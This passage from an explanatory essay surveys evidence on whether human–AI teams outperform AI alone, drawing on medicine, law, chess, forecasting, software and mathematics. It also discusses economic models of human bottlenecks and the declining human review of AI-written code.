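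Part of the difficulty was that physicians followed the AI more often when they thought a cited source supported its answer, even if the answer was wrong. They adopted correct advice 77 percent of the time when they thought a source supported it, compared with 34 percent otherwise. When the AI was wrong and they had the correct answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23 cases where a source seemed to support the AI, compared with 23 of 25 where none did. The numbers for wrong advice are small, but they suggest that evidence which helps people accept good advice can also make bad advice more persuasive.

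A team beats a stronger AI only if the person corrects more of the AI's answers than they spoil, as the formula for team accuracy in the previous section implies. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) examines whether clinicians did this in seven datasets. The clinicians answered, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together |
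|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Bleeding in bowel videos | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Inflamed areas in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Growths in the large bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% |

In the last three tasks, where clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI, the teams did better than either alone. In the first four, the AI was better than the clinicians, and the teams did worse than the AI alone. Five of the seven studies used simulated AI advice, so the AI's mistakes may not have been typical of real systems.

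By Campagner and colleagues' counts, most of the lost accuracy in the four unsuccessful tasks came from clinicians trusting the AI too little. Clinicians who were wrong when the AI was right kept their answer in 66 percent of cases, and so held on to a wrong answer 1,339 times. They gave up a correct answer only 169 times, keeping it in 86 percent of the cases where the AI was wrong. The researchers nonetheless call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

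This kind of failure may be easier to fix, because people could learn to defer to the AI more often. That would bring a team closer to output parity, but the AI would also decide more of the cases.

### Legal research

In law, the evidence on how AI compares with lawyers is better than the evidence on how lawyers perform when they use AI. Kahn describes a test in which the evaluation company Vals AI scored legal research reports for accuracy, authority and appropriateness. Lawyers with ordinary digital search tools scored 69 percent, ChatGPT scored 74 percent, and three specialised legal AI tools scored between 76 and 78 percent. The test left out several of the best-known legal AI products. It also had no group of lawyers working with AI, so it can't show whether such a group would have beaten the AI tools alone.

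A litigator at the law firm Quinn Emanuel says AI now writes first drafts of legal memos there and junior lawyers check them. Senior lawyers often benefit most, the litigator says, because they can quickly judge whether an argument is sound and whether it will work in front of a particular judge. This is only one person's account, but it describes the kind of division of labour that did better in the 2026 review. The lawyers' task also depends partly on knowledge the AI may not have.

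### What people add

In the inventory game, people saw the same sales figures and product descriptions as the AI, but they made different mistakes. Sometimes an order never arrived, yet the algorithm kept counting it as incoming stock and recommended ordering too little. The AI didn't always detect this error, and people often ordered more than the AI suggested. They also reacted to sudden changes in demand. They ordered fewer blazers than the AI suggested in summer and more than it suggested as autumn approached.

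A better AI could learn to do all of these things. Baek and colleagues found that people improved on the AI by using the same kind of reasoning the AI had used to improve on the algorithm. People's advantage in such tasks is fragile because it depends on which mistakes the current model happens to make.

A person's private information is a more lasting contribution. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI can each detect 70 percent of cases, and each wrongly suspects the disease in 1 percent of healthy people. If only one of them is consulted and suspects the disease, the chance that the patient has it is about 6.5 percent, which may be too low to justify treatment. If the doctor relies on what they notice at the bedside and the AI on laboratory results, and both suspect the disease, the chance rises to 83 percent.

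But private information doesn't always stay private. Once the doctor types the bedside observations into the system, the AI can use them too. The doctor is still needed to examine the patient, but perhaps not to make the diagnosis. A sensor or camera might eventually collect some of the same information. People will keep this advantage longest where others tell them things they would not tell a machine, or where the useful details are hard to put into words.

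Experiments are least able to measure what people contribute by choosing goals, because the researchers have already decided what counts as success. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that the usual test for synergy measures only whether the team was more accurate than its members, not how large the gain was or how much time and effort it took. A poor doctor and a poor AI can achieve synergy by being slightly more accurate together, even if their joint accuracy is still poor. A better average can also hide worse results for one group of patients.

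An experiment with beauty advertisements, also described by Kahn, shows that whether to leave work to AI can depend on the goal. Advertisements made entirely by AI increased the click rate by 19 percent, while those that people made and AI then edited did worse than those people made alone. If the goal is clicks, the company should leave the work to the AI. But viewers who knew that AI had made an advertisement were almost a third less likely to buy the product. The company therefore has to decide how open to be with its customers, which it can't do by comparing click rates.

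People have a continuing part in a human–AI team when they discover what they want during the work. For example, a patient may only realise that they would rather avoid surgery after hearing what recovery involves. That preference changes which treatment is best, even if the AI predicts each treatment's medical results better than any doctor. A person who only chooses a goal before the work begins isn't part of the team. The company could tell an AI to label its advertisements honestly and then let it do everything else.

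## How the human contribution changed in chess, forecasting, software and mathematics

Most of the experiments in the previous section tested people with one AI at one moment. Premise 5 is about what happens as AI improves, and the history of a field is better evidence for that. In chess, forecasting, software and mathematics, AI has already caught up with strong experts on at least some kinds of work, so these fields offer evidence on whether teams of people and AI then beat AI alone, and for how long.

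### Chess

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½. Kasparov then proposed Advanced Chess, in which each player could consult a computer during the game. He tried it in León, Spain, in June 1998 against Veselin Topalov, another of the world's best players. They had an hour each per game and drew the match 3–3. Kasparov later recalled that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, and that the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. Both players used computers, so the match couldn't show whether a human with a computer would beat a computer alone.

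Eight years after Deep Blue's victory, freestyle chess tournaments showed that teams of people and computers were still better than computers alone. Anyone could enter these online events with any mixture of people and machines. The first big one, in June 2005, attracted Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer that beat the grandmaster Michael Adams 5½–½ later that month. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that both Hydra machines went out before the last eight. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers. Only one was a machine playing by itself, and a grandmaster with a weaker machine "completely outclassed" it, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*.

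The winning team, ZackS, was two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, rated 1685 and 1381. Grandmasters are usually rated around 2500. Many people had guessed that a grandmaster was behind the team, perhaps Kasparov himself. Kasparov made their victory famous as proof that weak players with a good method could beat both a strong computer and strong players with a worse method. Sceptics suspect that the amateurs mostly played whatever their programs recommended.

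Cramton and Stephen's own account, in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), falls between these versions. They usually considered no more than three moves in a position, some from their own experience and others that the programs agreed on. Each analysed different continuations, and they compared the evaluations of two chess programs, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They say they knew how each program tended to misjudge certain positions, but admit that they struggled in very complicated ones, where they ran out of time.

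Their decisive win, against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, illustrates this. Stephen had already tested the opening in hundreds of games on the server where engines play each other. In a position that was fine for Black according to opening books, he advanced a pawn on move 16, an idea he had found in a correspondence game months before. On move 23 the team passed over the move that almost every engine ranked first and played a queen move that made it awkward for Dobrov to advance his central pawns. They played the engines' choice one move later.

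So the amateurs did steer, though they did much of it before the game began. Their account can't show how often an engine alone would have chosen the same moves, and they may have steered less on other occasions. In ChessBase's *Brilliancy in computer assisted chess*, a commentator on the second freestyle event presents one of ZackS's games as a "centaur", meaning a human–computer team, against "the pure power of the machine", with ZackS as the machine.

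Playing well with a computer was also a separate skill. Among people who competed both with and without engines, those who were stronger at ordinary chess did no better, or even did worse, in centaur (human-plus-engine) events.

The teams' lead in these events shrank within a few years. In June 2007 a 32-processor computer called Mission Control, playing without human help, finished first among 112 entrants in the qualifying stage of the sixth tournament (ChessBase, 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*), but came sixth of ten in the final. The winner was Vasik Rajlich, the programmer of a leading engine, who played with his wife Iweta, an international master and an expert on one of the openings (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). By 2017 an engine won a major freestyle event and the best human-computer team came third. Luck plays some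 part in any single tournament, but these results suggest that the teams' advantage in games of about an hour lasted for ten to twenty years after Deep Blue.

### Chess with days to think

People kept contributing longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the rules allow engines. Leonardo Ljubičić won the 28th world championship with four wins and 12 draws, in a final where players drew 87 percent of the games. He told an interviewer that success depended on having the patience to "feed the computer with more good ideas than your opponent" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2016).

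Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd championship, gives an example of such an idea. Against the Russian champion Evgeny Lobanov in 2017, he played a bishop move he had prepared before the game. People and engines had overlooked the move because it seems to lose a piece. It becomes clear only several moves later that White can sacrifice the bishop and win. A month after the game ended, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position and played a different move.

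Edwards was still confident in *American Chess Magazine* (2023), writing that the machines were "nowhere near powerful enough to make the moves" and that the best players kept that decision for themselves. He is gloomier in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), because engines built on neural networks had become so strong. His own world title took only two wins, one of them due to a clerical error. In another game he manoeuvred for about 40 moves to persuade his opponent to push a single pawn, as part of a plan too long for the engines to calculate. Without that push, the plan would have required more than 50 moves with no capture or pawn move, and the rules allow a player to claim a draw after 50.

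In the next world championship final, every game that the players finished was a draw. The *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025) from ICCF, the body that runs correspondence chess, lists 126 draws and 10 wins. All ten wins were awarded because one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, died. The ten players who received them had drawn all their other games and shared the title. In many tournaments about 98 percent of games are now drawn, according to Nickel's *Not all draws are the same* (2025). Organisers have begun testing a scoring system that gives more points in a draw to the side that ends with more material.

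So many correspondence chess games end in draws that it is hard to tell whether the players still add anything. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a serious mistake. If so, two teams with strong enough engines will draw however good their ideas are, and an engine playing alone would draw with them too. Teams have therefore achieved a sort of permanent output parity with AI in correspondence chess, because the AI can't do better than a draw. The player still decides every move, but somebody who always accepted the engine's choice would probably do just as well.

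### Can AI forecast better than trained people?

Narayanan and Kapoor think unavoidable uncertainty limits how well anyone can forecast. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The prediction would still hold if AI only matched them.

ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, on two kinds of question. Dataset questions are about, for example, whether a published economic statistic will rise by a certain date. Market questions come from prediction platforms and more often concern one-off events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable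 from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI company's system had done before.

The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions, and the estimate gets less reliable with time. It also notes that the margins of error overlap so much that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

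Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects more strongly to the old baseline. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its objections are specific. The superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. Some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, can be answered from a sports database. AI systems may also copy prediction-market prices. When GPT-4.5, an earlier model, could see those prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them.

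Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test in which an AI matched but did not beat the market at predicting US interest-rate decisions. The company says superforecasters were certain of a cut in September 2025, while the market put the chance in the low 90s. The difference is real but small, and the company chose the example. Copying the market is also a fairly good strategy, since none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench has demonstrably beaten the market price they were shown.

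Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of the old baseline by pitting ten professional forecasters against AI "bots" on fresh questions. It scores the bots on each question as

score = 100 × ln(p_bots / p_pros)

where p_bots and p_pros are the probabilities that the ten best bots and the ten professionals, each combined into a team, gave to what actually happened. A negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average for each season:

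| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In mid-2025, if the bots gave the eventual outcome a 50 percent chance, the professionals would typically have given it about 61 percent. By summer 2026 the professionals' figure would have been 50.1 percent, and two equally good sides would show a gap at least that large by chance about 94 percent of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the ten best bots, so building a good forecasting AI still takes some skill.

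AI has also won an open competition. The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and bots and has about fifty questions each season. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in spring 2026 and an AI came third. On August 20 a bot led the summer cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. In September Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the cup for the first time. Luck can greatly affect the rankings with about fifty questions, so the comparison between two fixed teams is better evidence about who is more accurate in general.

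The prediction has therefore held so far. AI went from clearly worse than trained people to about equal in roughly a year, and no good evidence yet shows that it is meaningfully better. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the limits of forecasting, the bots' scores should level off near zero. The change from −1.25 to −0.26 is too small to show whether the scores are leveling off or the bots are about to overtake the professionals.

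People may also keep an advantage on less standard questions, such as conditional ones that ask how likely a stock market crash is if a certain party wins the next election. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, but says it is unclear how well this carries over to conditional ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on these, and experts Alexander spoke to thought it was still behind the best superforecasters.

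Both human and AI forecasters have been bad at predicting AI itself. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems that year. These are famous hard problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis.

### Forecasting with an AI

None of those results shows whether a person with an AI forecasts better than the AI alone. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) tested this in a small pilot study with students and other adults in Berkeley, California. Participants worked in teams of three, some with a language model and some without, but each entered their own forecasts on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Ming sorted the people who had AI into three groups by how they used it. Scores are average squared errors multiplied by 100, so lower is better, and always answering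 50 percent would score 25.

| Forecasters | Average error |
|---|---|
| People without AI (35 people) | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer (24) | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to confirm their own guess (9) | 31.7 |
| "Cyborgs", who reasoned back and forth with the AI (9) | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | 5.5 |
| Polymarket's own prices | 3.5 |

The cyborgs did better than all four models, the best of which scored 4.6. They tended to explore what might make a forecast wrong while the model supplied the data. They scored higher than other people who had AI on curiosity, intellectual humility and the ability to see other people's perspectives. Ming says they matched or exceeded the market, though their average error was slightly higher than the market's.

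But there were only nine cyborgs, and Ming identified them afterwards from how they had worked, so nobody knows whether telling other people to work the same way would help. The 42 people with AI had an average error of about 13.5, far worse than the AI alone. Even those who mostly adopted the AI's answers had nearly twice its average error. The study is weak evidence that teams can currently beat the best forecasting AI, but it is a good reason to run a larger experiment, which Ming is preparing.

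A more dependable approach may be to combine separate forecasts by formula, without asking anyone to judge the AI's answer. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tried this on 4,974 questions. About nine in ten already had a forecast from a prediction market or a crowd of human forecasters, and the rest had one from a statistical model. Leaving out some later corrections, combining an existing forecast g with a language model's independent forecast f works like the umbrella example. If a market says 70 percent, the model says 55 percent and the model's weight λ is 0.2, the combined forecast is 67 percent. The best weight, which anyone with a record of past questions can estimate, is

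λ = −E[(f − g)(g − y)] / E[(f − g)²]

where E means the average over many questions, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This is positive when the model tends to be lower than the market on questions where the market is too high, and higher where it is too low.

The best of the four language models had an error 25 percent higher than that of the existing forecasts after those forecasts were statistically corrected. Combining the sources was still 3.35 percent more accurate than using the corrected forecasts alone. When the models were given the existing forecast before making their own, their potential contribution fell by about half.

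Here the machines were fairly old models and weaker forecasters than the people, but a person could correct a stronger AI in the same way. The result also suggests that people should write down their own forecast before looking at the AI's. The gain was only a few percent, and it was smaller for questions on which many people had already forecast, which fits the clue model in the previous section.

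### Software

In early 2025, AI could make good programmers slower. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

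The developers knew their projects' unwritten requirements, and the AI often produced code they had to correct or discard. That finding applies to the tools available at the time. METR began a follow-up later that year and described it in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the original trial now took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent less, though both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no benefit. The true gain was probably bigger, because many developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR concluded that its design no longer gave a reliable measurement.

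Both trials measured augmentation by comparing people who had AI with people who didn't. METR's time horizons measure AI working alone. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how many hours they take a skilled person. In March 2025 the horizon was about one hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

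A model with a horizon of 27 hours still fails half the tasks of that length, so a developer who can tell which ones failed is very useful unless an automatic test can do the same. Much ordinary programming lacks the automatic tests that METR's tasks have. Even when a program passes every test, a customer may reject it because it does something nobody wanted, and a developer who knows the customer could have predicted this.

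Nobody has measured whether a developer with one of these models does better than the model alone. Such an experiment would need tasks whose requirements are not fully written down, since the developer should matter most on those. It would also need a way to count the time people spend reviewing the AI's code, which the next section discusses. Without such an experiment, the history of software shows that AI working alone improved very quickly, but not how long people will keep improving its work.

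### Mathematics

Mathematicians and AI have divided the work in very different ways within a single year. In the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, people supplied the problem and the AI did the rest. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how OpenAI applied the same approach in October to about 4,000 problems, giving an unreleased model mostly one prompt for each. The model produced 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, about 9 percent.

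The people involved contributed very little to each solution, but they chose the problems, many of which other mathematicians had posed. People were also needed at the end to check the work. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three preprints because of a sign error. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45 percent of the papers came with proofs that a computer could check, and somebody had to read the argument in the others.

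The proof of the Riemann hypothesis a month later involved more human guidance. Levent Alpöge, the mathematician behind the Jacobian counterexample, works at Anthropic and found the proof with Claude. He guided the approach for much of the way, until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). So Alpöge contributed a sense of which direction to take, which mattered most early on. Claude finished the proof, which was 17 million lines of code, too long for anyone to check by reading.

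The case shows that the human contribution needn't shrink steadily as AI improves. The year's most famous result came after AI had produced hundreds of others almost by itself, yet it had more human help than they did. This doesn't mean that the hardest problems always need a person. Nobody has reported giving Claude the same problem and the same computing time without Alpöge, so the guidance may have been essential, or may only have saved time. Alpöge is also an exceptional mathematician with close access to the model, and a less expert partner might have steered Claude the wrong way.

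A likely explanation is that people and AI move on to harder problems together. Once a model can solve a problem from one prompt, a mathematician has little reason to work on it, and the teamwork shifts to problems the model can't yet solve alone. People remain useful as long as their guidance helps with problems slightly too hard for the model. But teamwork on any one kind of problem could be useful only very briefly. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem went from a project that one researcher directed to one that a thousand agents completed without steering within weeks, although the agents started with a list of intermediate results.

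### Why the period of useful teamwork varied

The four histories look like this side by side:

| Field | When AI alone reached expert level | Whether teams then beat AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, about an hour a game | 1997 | Yes in 2005, probably not by 2017 |
| Correspondence chess | Hard to date | Players still found winning ideas in 2017, but nearly all games are now drawn |
| Forecasting | 2026 | Nine people did in a pilot study, against older or general models |
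| Software | 2026, on tasks with checkable answers | Not tested |
| Mathematics | 2026, on many open problems | Possibly on the Riemann hypothesis |

Chess is the only one of the four fields where a human partner clearly no longer helps the AI, at least in faster games. People remained useful for a long time, partly because engines improved slowly by today's standards. Suppose that in some job AI first becomes helpful when it can handle one-hour tasks, and that people stop improving on it once it can handle 32-hour tasks, which is five doublings later. If AI's time horizon doubles every year, people have five years in which working with AI is better than leaving the work to it. At METR's current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, they have a year and a half. The two thresholds are invented, but whatever the thresholds are, faster progress shortens the period even if people and AI complement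 each other as well as before.

Time to think also helped. Edwards could spend weeks on an idea the engines had rated poorly, which Cramton and Stephen couldn't do with an hour on the clock. When people have to answer at the AI's speed, they lose much of their chance to find its mistakes.

When results are easy to check, a team can find out which member to trust, but developers can also train an AI without human guidance, and users can run it without human review. This is true of chess results and computer-checked proofs. Forecasts also have clear answers, though some take months to arrive. AI still caught up with the professionals in about a year, so slow feedback alone is unlikely to protect a profession for long.

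Chess is a good guide to jobs in which the goal is fixed and all the relevant information is available, such as proving a stated theorem or making a program pass a set of tests. It is a worse guide to jobs in which people have private information or must decide what they want, because a chess player has no private information to add and no goal to choose. For example, a government may care less about the accuracy of a forecast than about whether anyone has asked the right question.

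Chess also makes the future of human-AI teams look too secure. A correspondence player with a good engine can hold any opponent to a draw, however powerful the opponent's computer is. Forecasting may have a similar limit, if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about uncertainty. But no such limit is known for how much mathematics an AI can prove or how much software it can write, so a team that falls behind in those fields could fall far behind.

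## Whether competition removes the human step

A company may remove people from its process even when they improve an AI's work, if competitors finish much sooner without them. Whether premise 5 holds therefore depends partly on how long people take and on what a company loses by skipping them.

### Ten hours out of eleven

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as far as that part took up time in the first place. Amdahl's law puts this as a formula:

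speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where

- p is the share of the original time that goes on the part that gets faster;
- s is how many times faster that part becomes.

Suppose a project takes 100 hours. A person does 10 hours of it, and AI does the other 90 a hundred times faster than before, so p is 0.9 and s is 100. The AI's part now takes 0.9 hours and the whole project takes 10.9, a speed-up of about 9.2. The person's share of the time rises from 10 percent to 92 percent. Even an infinitely fast AI could not get the project below 10 hours. But if AI also did the person's part a hundred times faster, the project would take one hour.

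Some people conclude from this that the person has become a delay, which competitors will remove because they could then deliver almost eleven times as fast. Others conclude that the person has become the scarce part of the project. In their view, anyone can buy the 0.9 hours of AI work, so a company's success depends on who does the other ten hours, and those people's work becomes more valuable. Amdahl's law can't show who is right, because it leaves out how well AI would do the person's part.

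It also sometimes overstates how much the delay matters. In 1988 another computer scientist, John Gustafson, observed that people with more computing power tend to take on bigger problems. Suppose the AI's share of the project grows a hundredfold, while the person still needs only ten hours to direct it. The human–AI team then takes 100 hours and an AI-only system takes about 90. As a project grows, people who make a few large decisions slow it down much less than people who check every piece of it.

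Some projects also include steps that neither people nor AI can speed up. If this project included 500 hours of growing cells in a laboratory, the team would need 511 hours and the AI-only system 501, so removing the person would save only about 2 percent of the time.

### When the remaining human work gains value

The view that the last human steps become more valuable rests on a model that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. The model multiplies the quality of every step to get the value of the product, so one bad step, which economists call a weak link, can ruin the whole product. Kremer named the model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

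Suppose a product needs ten steps and each goes right 90 percent of the time. A person who raises the last step's success rate to 99 percent increases the chance of a working product by 3.5 percentage points. If AI has already raised the other nine steps to 99 percent, the same improvement adds 8.2 points. The person's skill is the same in both cases, but it makes more difference in the second because fewer products fail at another step.

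In 2026 the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb added that a worker who hands some tasks to a machine has more time for the rest. For example, a worker might have 10 hours for five tasks, with the quality of each task equal to the hours spent on it. The product's quality is the five task qualities multiplied together, so two hours on each task gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. A machine can do any of the tasks at quality 3.

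| Who does the tasks | Quality of the product |
|---|---|
| The worker does all five | 32 |
| The machine does all five | 243 |
| The machine does four, and the worker spends ten hours on the fifth | 810 |

The machine does every task better than the worker used to, but the company still does best by keeping the worker. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that counting the tasks AI can do overstates job losses when tasks depend on one another in this way.

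Once the machine's quality passes 10, it does the fifth task better than a worker who spends all day on it, and the company no longer needs the worker. The worker may therefore be most valuable shortly before that point. The example also assumes that nobody minds the worker taking ten hours. If customers won't wait that long, the company may switch to the machine when its quality is well below 10. And the worker's pay rises only if few other people can do the fifth task, since otherwise they will compete for it.

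### Where people limit AI's output now

Software provides the best evidence, because programmers leave records of every stage of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. These are the combined effects of three generations of tools:

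| What they counted | Output with AI tools, as a multiple of output without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every stage from writing code to releasing a product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work later stages still need, such as reviewing changes. Part of the shrinkage may come from how they counted, since one release can contain more improvements than it used to.

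They estimate how easily AI's output can stand in for human effort at the next stage with a number called the elasticity of substitution. It is zero if neither can replace the other at all, and very large if they are interchangeable. Their estimate is 0.25. If the two inputs count equally, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, a stage's output is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the AI's output from the stage before, H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling X raises Y by 21 percent. Making X infinite raises it by only 26 percent. So at this elasticity, a company that already has twice as much code gains almost nothing from having more, unless people also do more reviewing or the reviewing needs fewer people. Demirer and colleagues say that future progress depends on whether AI produces code that needs less review, or takes over the later stages too.

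Customers may set a further limit. In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people need time to find them.

A company that is short of reviewers can also review less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer produced 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

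The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. When people did review, they also commented less often. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent, and the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half.

These percentages and the growth in volume imply that people reviewed over twice as many changes as before, while the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Human review grew more slowly than the volume of changes, and the company responded mostly by skipping it.

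The company saw no obvious harm. The share of changes it later reversed did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. But He and colleagues point out that these measures can miss faults and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit how much developers could spend on it, so other companies may have moved more slowly.

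AI reviewers have not removed the human bottleneck elsewhere either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79 percent of the developers surveyed used AI to understand proposed changes or guide their review. Between 39 and 46 percent used it to draft comments with human supervision, and 13 to 23 percent let it comment by itself. Developers who used AI in this way still struggled with the volume. Interviews suggested that many had turned to it because they already had too much to review.

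Human review is also declining in projects that develop AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found less human review as signs of automation increased. Changes with traceable AI authorship were less likely to get a human review than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted how much each contributor counted, so a few very productive contributors may account for it. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell for changes of every kind, including those with no sign of AI.

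AI companies still use a lot of human work. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, but that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), about 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the production code.

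That 88 percent is a share of changes, not of hours worked. A change counts the same whether a person typed one sentence of instructions or rewrote half the code, so human involvement could shrink a great deal before the figure changed. The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, reports that he also said people would keep overseeing the process. Both statements can be true, because AI can speed up most of the work while people continue to approve it.

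### Why tools become agents

In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people would not be content with AI that only gives advice. Some researchers had proposed building such "tool AIs" because they seemed safer than agents that act by themselves. Branwen gave two reasons to expect agents to win. An agent is faster and cheaper to use because it doesn't have to wait for a person. It can also become better at thinking because it can decide which data to collect, which experiment to run next and how long to spend on a problem, while a tool relies on a person for these choices.

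Coding tools have developed much as he predicted. Demirer and colleagues studied three generations of them: tools that suggest code as a programmer types, agents that edit code alongside the programmer, and agents that work on a task without oversight until they finish. Adopting the first kind raised commits by about 40 percent, adding the second raised the total gain to 140 percent, and adding the third brought it to 180 percent. Companies gave the tools more independence because it increased output. So far, though, this has removed people from writing code more than from deciding what to release.

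In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that people focus too much on how intelligent a single AI might be and too little on what companies could do with workers they can copy. A company could run thousands of copies of an exceptionally good AI engineer, or copy a whole team that works well together. Copies of an AI chief executive could read every customer's complaint and review every pull request, then merge what they had learned. A human chief executive has to trust summaries from managers, who may have reasons to leave things out.

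Such a company would not have the shortage of reviewers that He and colleagues found. Patel compares how it would accumulate knowledge to human social learning, so his argument is close to Hinton's, but it gives companies a reason to build what Hinton fears.

The main weakness of the argument is that the copies would make the same mistakes, so those reviewing a product would probably misjudge customers in the same way as the AI chief executive. Patel accepts that automated firms would still need markets to expose bad plans. But customers and competitors can do that from outside, so this limit doesn't show that the company needs people inside it.

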